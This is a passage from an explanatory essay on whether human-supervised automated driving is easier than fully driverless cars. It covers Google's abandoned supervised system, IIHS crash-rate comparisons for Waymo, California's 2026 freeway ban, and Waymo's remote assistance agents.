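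Pratt told Ackerman that in some ways the worst case is a car that needs its driver once every 200,000 miles, because most owners would never have to take over. A driver who did have to would be very badly prepared. But even if drivers missed every error, no more than five per million miles would get through, as the last row of the table shows. That is half as many as with the attentive driver and the poor system in the first row. Whether five is acceptable depends on how many of them cause a crash. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so if all five errors caused crashes, the car would be much worse than an ordinary driver.

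The catch rates in these examples are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how they change over years of ownership. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) argues that companies testing on public roads must estimate which failures to expect and how well their supervisors will handle those failures. Carmakers that sell partial automation need the same two estimates.

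### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, once planned to sell a supervised system. In autumn 2012, it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the highway part of their commute. The employees had to merge by hand, settle into a lane and then switch the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew they were on camera.

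Drivers who used Google's autopilot feature liked it, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But within weeks, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), drivers were not paying enough attention. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* adds that others napped or put on makeup.

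Google considered features to keep drivers engaged but decided to build cars that needed no human intervention. It thought getting bored people to pay attention was probably just as hard as getting a car to drive itself. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

This evidence is anecdotal. Google published no count of how often people looked away and had no comparison with ordinary commutes, and by 2015 it had an interest in defending its strategy. But the account is more believable because the company gave up an early product over what it saw. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017 that the company had considered highway automation a quick way to get on the market. The volunteers also behaved much like the drivers who relaxed within weeks in later field trials.

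Google still needed human supervisors for testing. Its trained test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond when the car signalled them to take over (Fortune, 2016), which it did 272 times between September 2014 and November 2015. So people can supervise well when it is their job, they have been trained for it, and the car alerts them. An owner on the way home from work has none of these advantages when the car fails without warning.

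During the same period, the average distance between these failures rose nearly sevenfold, from 785 miles to 5,318. If drivers had gone from missing 1% of the failures to missing about 7%, that would have cancelled out the gain.

### Easier to build, to prove safe or to supervise

People who call human-machine hybrids easier than driverless cars may mean that they are easier to build, prove safe or supervise. Hybrids are clearly easier to build, because engineers can leave the rare situations to the driver. They aren't easier to prove safe, since researchers have to test the driver and the machine together, and they get harder to supervise as the automation improves.

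| Type of hybrid | Easier to build than a driverless car? | Easier to prove safe? | Does someone have to watch while the machine drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fridman's car | The driving software is, but monitoring the driver is harder | No | Yes, with more help |
| Level 3 automation | Perhaps not | No | No, but the driver must respond to a warning |
| Guardian and emergency braking | Yes, because they can leave the driving to the person | Yes | No |
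| A driverless car with remote assistance | No, because it has to stay safe while it waits | No | No |

Google's objection is about people who have to watch a machine drive, so it applies fully to partial automation. It also applies to Fridman's car unless his monitoring works far better than anything researchers have tested. Level 3 avoids the objection by letting drivers look away, but loses much of what made hybrids easier to build. Pratt calculated that a car at 65 mph must detect trouble about 1,500 feet ahead to give its driver 15 seconds of warning. He thought Level 3 might be as difficult as Level 4.

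The objection doesn't apply to Guardian because the driver never stops driving. Researchers have also shown that automatic emergency braking, the simplest system of this kind, prevents crashes, but they have not shown this for partial automation.

With haptic shared control, the driver keeps steering alongside the machine but can still stop paying attention. De Winter and his co-authors ended their debate by agreeing that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones.

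Mindell's broader point, that useful machines keep people around them, also still holds. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists the people that automated vehicles can be expected to depend on, including supervisors, responders and maintainers, some of whom work remotely. But if every driverless taxi with a support team counts as a hybrid, we can no longer infer much about whether a car needs a driver from the claim that hybrids are easier.

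Remote staff can help a car in trouble only if it first stops somewhere safe, so that they have time to work out what to do. Pratt doubted that someone in a call center could take over suddenly, for the same reason that a driver who has stopped watching can't. But engineers then have to build a car that detects when it is in trouble and can always reach a safe place to stop, which is a large part of building a driverless car.

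## What does the record of driverless cars say about that argument?

Waymo's taxis have shown that a car can drive without a person at the wheel even if it can't handle every rare situation. They carry passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, and on city streets they crash less often than human drivers. But they still fail in some situations that most drivers find easy. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

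### Where driverless taxis operate

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operates in 15 metropolitan areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), though other news reports give 13 or 14.

Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. In September, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cited Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in newer markets such as Denver. The 12 service areas on his list for which a size is available total about 1,500 square miles. Waymo added nearly 250 more in October, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Together, these areas still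 cover less than a tenth of 1% of the country's land.

In February, Waymo (2026) said its 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. At that pace, they took less than two and a half days to cover 1.3 million miles, the total that Google's test fleet had driven by 2016. But Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was only about one mile in 14,000.

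Waymo's rivals are harder to assess. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have robotaxi services in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China. But Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate, so the safety evidence below is about Waymo and may not apply to other operators.

### Fewer crashes on city streets

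The best independent evidence comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They had to account for a large difference in reporting. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving a self-driving car, but human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or involved a car that wasn't driving itself, which left 736 with usable descriptions.

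Three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was always yes if an airbag had deployed, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases on which they didn't. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against the driverless cars. Of the 159 crashes that qualified, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

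Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared the cars' crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways because the cars did not use them without a driver at the time.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference for Waymo (95% confidence interval) |
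|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer (60–75%) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% fewer (63–98%) |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% fewer (65% fewer to 3% more) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% fewer (41–74%) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% fewer (60–94%) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% more (62% fewer to 3.7 times as many) |
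| Caused an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer (68–89%) |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have run into the vehicle ahead about 22 times instead of twice. Inattentive drivers cause this kind of crash, so a computer that can't be distracted by a phone has a clear advantage. The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes and could easily be due to chance.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crash the most, but this hardly affects the overall result. Human drivers driving the same number of miles in each city would have had about 192 crashes, three times as many as Waymo.

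### How far to trust the comparison

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. They set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate.

As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement. Across all companies, they found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had judged not reportable. If 16% of the 308 crashes should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human one. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had misjudged nearly half of the 308.

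The study also couldn't fully correct for differences in the roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. And the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve.

The injury figure flatters Waymo because 31 of its 64 cars were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to hurt. Empty cars matter in another way too. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, according to state data that Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed. At that share, a mile with a passenger takes 1.92 miles of driving:

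crashes per million passenger-carrying miles = 1.28 × 1.92 = 2.5

That is about 40% below the human rate, instead of 68%. This is the better comparison for someone who takes a Waymo instead of driving their own car, but it understates the reduction for someone who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, because taxis also drive empty between fares.

The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show that Waymo drives better than someone who is sober and paying attention. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

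*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported in early July that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wanted claims data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members priced automated miles differently. A car that crashes a third as often could still be expensive to insure if small knocks break costly sensors, so this request is consistent with the IIHS result.

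### Waymo's own studies and fatal crashes

Waymo's researchers have published comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that Waymo's driverless cars had 55% fewer crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. In 2025, they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and broke it down by type of crash. They either adjusted the human figures upward for unreported crashes or counted only crashes that people usually report, such as those in which an airbag deploys. These methods avoid having to judge hundreds of written descriptions, but the adjustment is an estimate, and there were few serious crashes.

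Waymo now claims an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injuries and a 95% reduction in serious crashes. It has an obvious interest in reporting large reductions, but its figure for injury crashes is almost the same as IIHS's 81%. IIHS can't confirm the figure for serious crashes because only two of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes caused a serious injury.

No driverless Waymo was in a fatal crash in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and the chance of none at that rate is e^(−1.1), or 33%. The record up to the end of 2024 is therefore weak evidence about deaths. But a fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold for deaths, in about 16 months.

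Two crashes helped to end other companies' programmes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though a safety driver was at the wheel to supervise it. In 2023, a driverless car from GM's company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her as it pulled over. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, but in this rare situation it was dangerous.

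### Roadworks and a police roadblock

Waymo's worst problems in 2026 were on freeways. It paused driverless freeway trips in May after several cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that service began to return in late July.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

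California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then also paused driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order covers only California. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

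The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. It has given no timetable, and as of early December there were no reports that it had lifted the restriction.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything. Crash statistics therefore don't count the incident, although a car driving among road workers could kill someone. The IIHS study left out freeways, so it can't show how safe Waymo is on them either.

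These failures support the premise that rare situations are the hard part. Roadworks are common, but crews lay out cones, signs and vehicles differently each time, and a police car holding back traffic is rarer still. Most drivers would understand both at a glance. As Waymo expands to new cities, its cars face a wider variety of situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had "no script".

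A fleet can also repeat a mistake in a way that human drivers rarely do, because every car runs much the same software. Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Shared software also means that a good fix protects every car, but the November incidents came after a recall that was supposed to fix the problem.

Partial automation is best suited to freeways, and Californians can still use it there because a person is responsible for handling roadworks. Some drivers fail to handle them, as in the fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia. A supervising driver can deal with the roadworks that Waymo's software could not, but only while watching the road.

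### What remote staff do

When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote employee. Futurism quotes a company letter saying that these agents answer requests the car initiates, and that the software can use or reject their advice. They don't steer or brake, though some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo told Congress in February that staff had never done this outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

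About 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that roughly half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

Waymo's cars needed this help fairly often. In California, they stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 206 miles or four times per 100 rides. If the whole fleet had needed help at that rate in February, each agent on duty would have handled a stop about every 36 minutes on average. The workload could be higher, because this estimate leaves out any questions that agents answered without the car stopping.

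Waymo's service is, in a loose sense, a human-machine hybrid. A person helps with roughly one ride in 25, and the service would probably work much less well without that help. But the machine alone handles everything that needs a response within seconds, whereas partial automation leaves many of those fast responses to the driver. Waymo's system therefore doesn't need the sudden remote takeovers that Pratt doubted were possible.

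### Bainbridge in the control room

Remote assistance avoids much of the monitoring problem, because agents respond to requests and don't have to watch a car that is driving normally. But it works only if the software detects that the car needs help. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, for example, it won't trigger a request.

A remote agent also starts with little idea of what has been happening around the car, as Bainbridge's operators did when they came into the control room. That matters less if the car can wait safely, as it can at the side of a quiet street but not in a freeway lane, so remote assistance suits city streets much better than freeways.

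Pooling the work makes it easier for agents to stay in practice. At California's rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would need help about 58 times. A full-time agent who handled a stop every 36 minutes would handle about 3,000 a year. If the software improved until it needed help a tenth as often, Waymo could give each agent ten times as many cars and the agent would get as much practice as before, while a driver supervising one car would get a tenth as much. This is an answer to Bainbridge's irony that the best automation gives its operators the least practice, though agents would still seldom see the rarest emergencies.

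Pooling creates a different weakness, because many cars can need help at once. If a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights and a tenth of the 1,200 cars there asked for help at the same time, they would send 120 requests to 70 agents, some of whom would already be busy. Such a surge would be worse if each agent served more cars.

If an agent gives bad advice and the software accepts it, it may also be unclear who is responsible, as Bainbridge warned. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies in February, calls the agents' role "important and little-understood". Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation to restrict how companies use remote staff.

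### From taxis to private cars

Waymo's success on city streets shows that a driverless car can work without being able to handle every rare situation. It can stay within an area its engineers know well, stop and ask for help, or take a different route. The company can also withdraw the service from a type of road, as it did with freeways. This works because its passengers want a ride and don't much mind which roads the car takes. Someone who had bought a driverless car to commute by freeway would have been left with one that couldn't make the trip.

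The claim that hybrids are easier to build has held up well. Google started its self-driving car project, which became Waymo, in 2009, and Waymo had about 4,000 cars 17 years later. Ford alone put more than half a million cars with BlueCruise on the road in 2025. These cars don't need detailed maps of every street or a control room, because the owner deals with whatever the software can't.

But there is now better evidence that driverless cars prevent crashes than that partial automation does, even though driverless cars have driven far fewer miles. One reason is that the machine drives every mile in Waymo's count, whereas researchers who study partial automation usually don't know whether the system was on.

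Private driverless cars would also need people to help them remotely. Waymo had 70 agents on duty for a fleet that drove four million miles a week. At that rate, a million private cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, would cover about 230 million miles a week and need about 4,000 agents on duty at any time, or one for every 250 cars. That seems affordable if owners pay a subscription, but the cars would also need a reliable data connection everywhere they went.

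Other costs are harder to spread. Waymo can keep its cars near depots, where staff clean and check the sensors, and a taxi can earn money for much of the day. A private car sits parked most of the time, and its owner might put off sensor repairs. Mapping is cheap per trip in a dense city, where thousands of cars use the same streets, but expensive on a country road that a few people drive each day. Drivers who want automation on roads like that will probably have to supervise it for years after city taxis no longer need anyone at the wheel.
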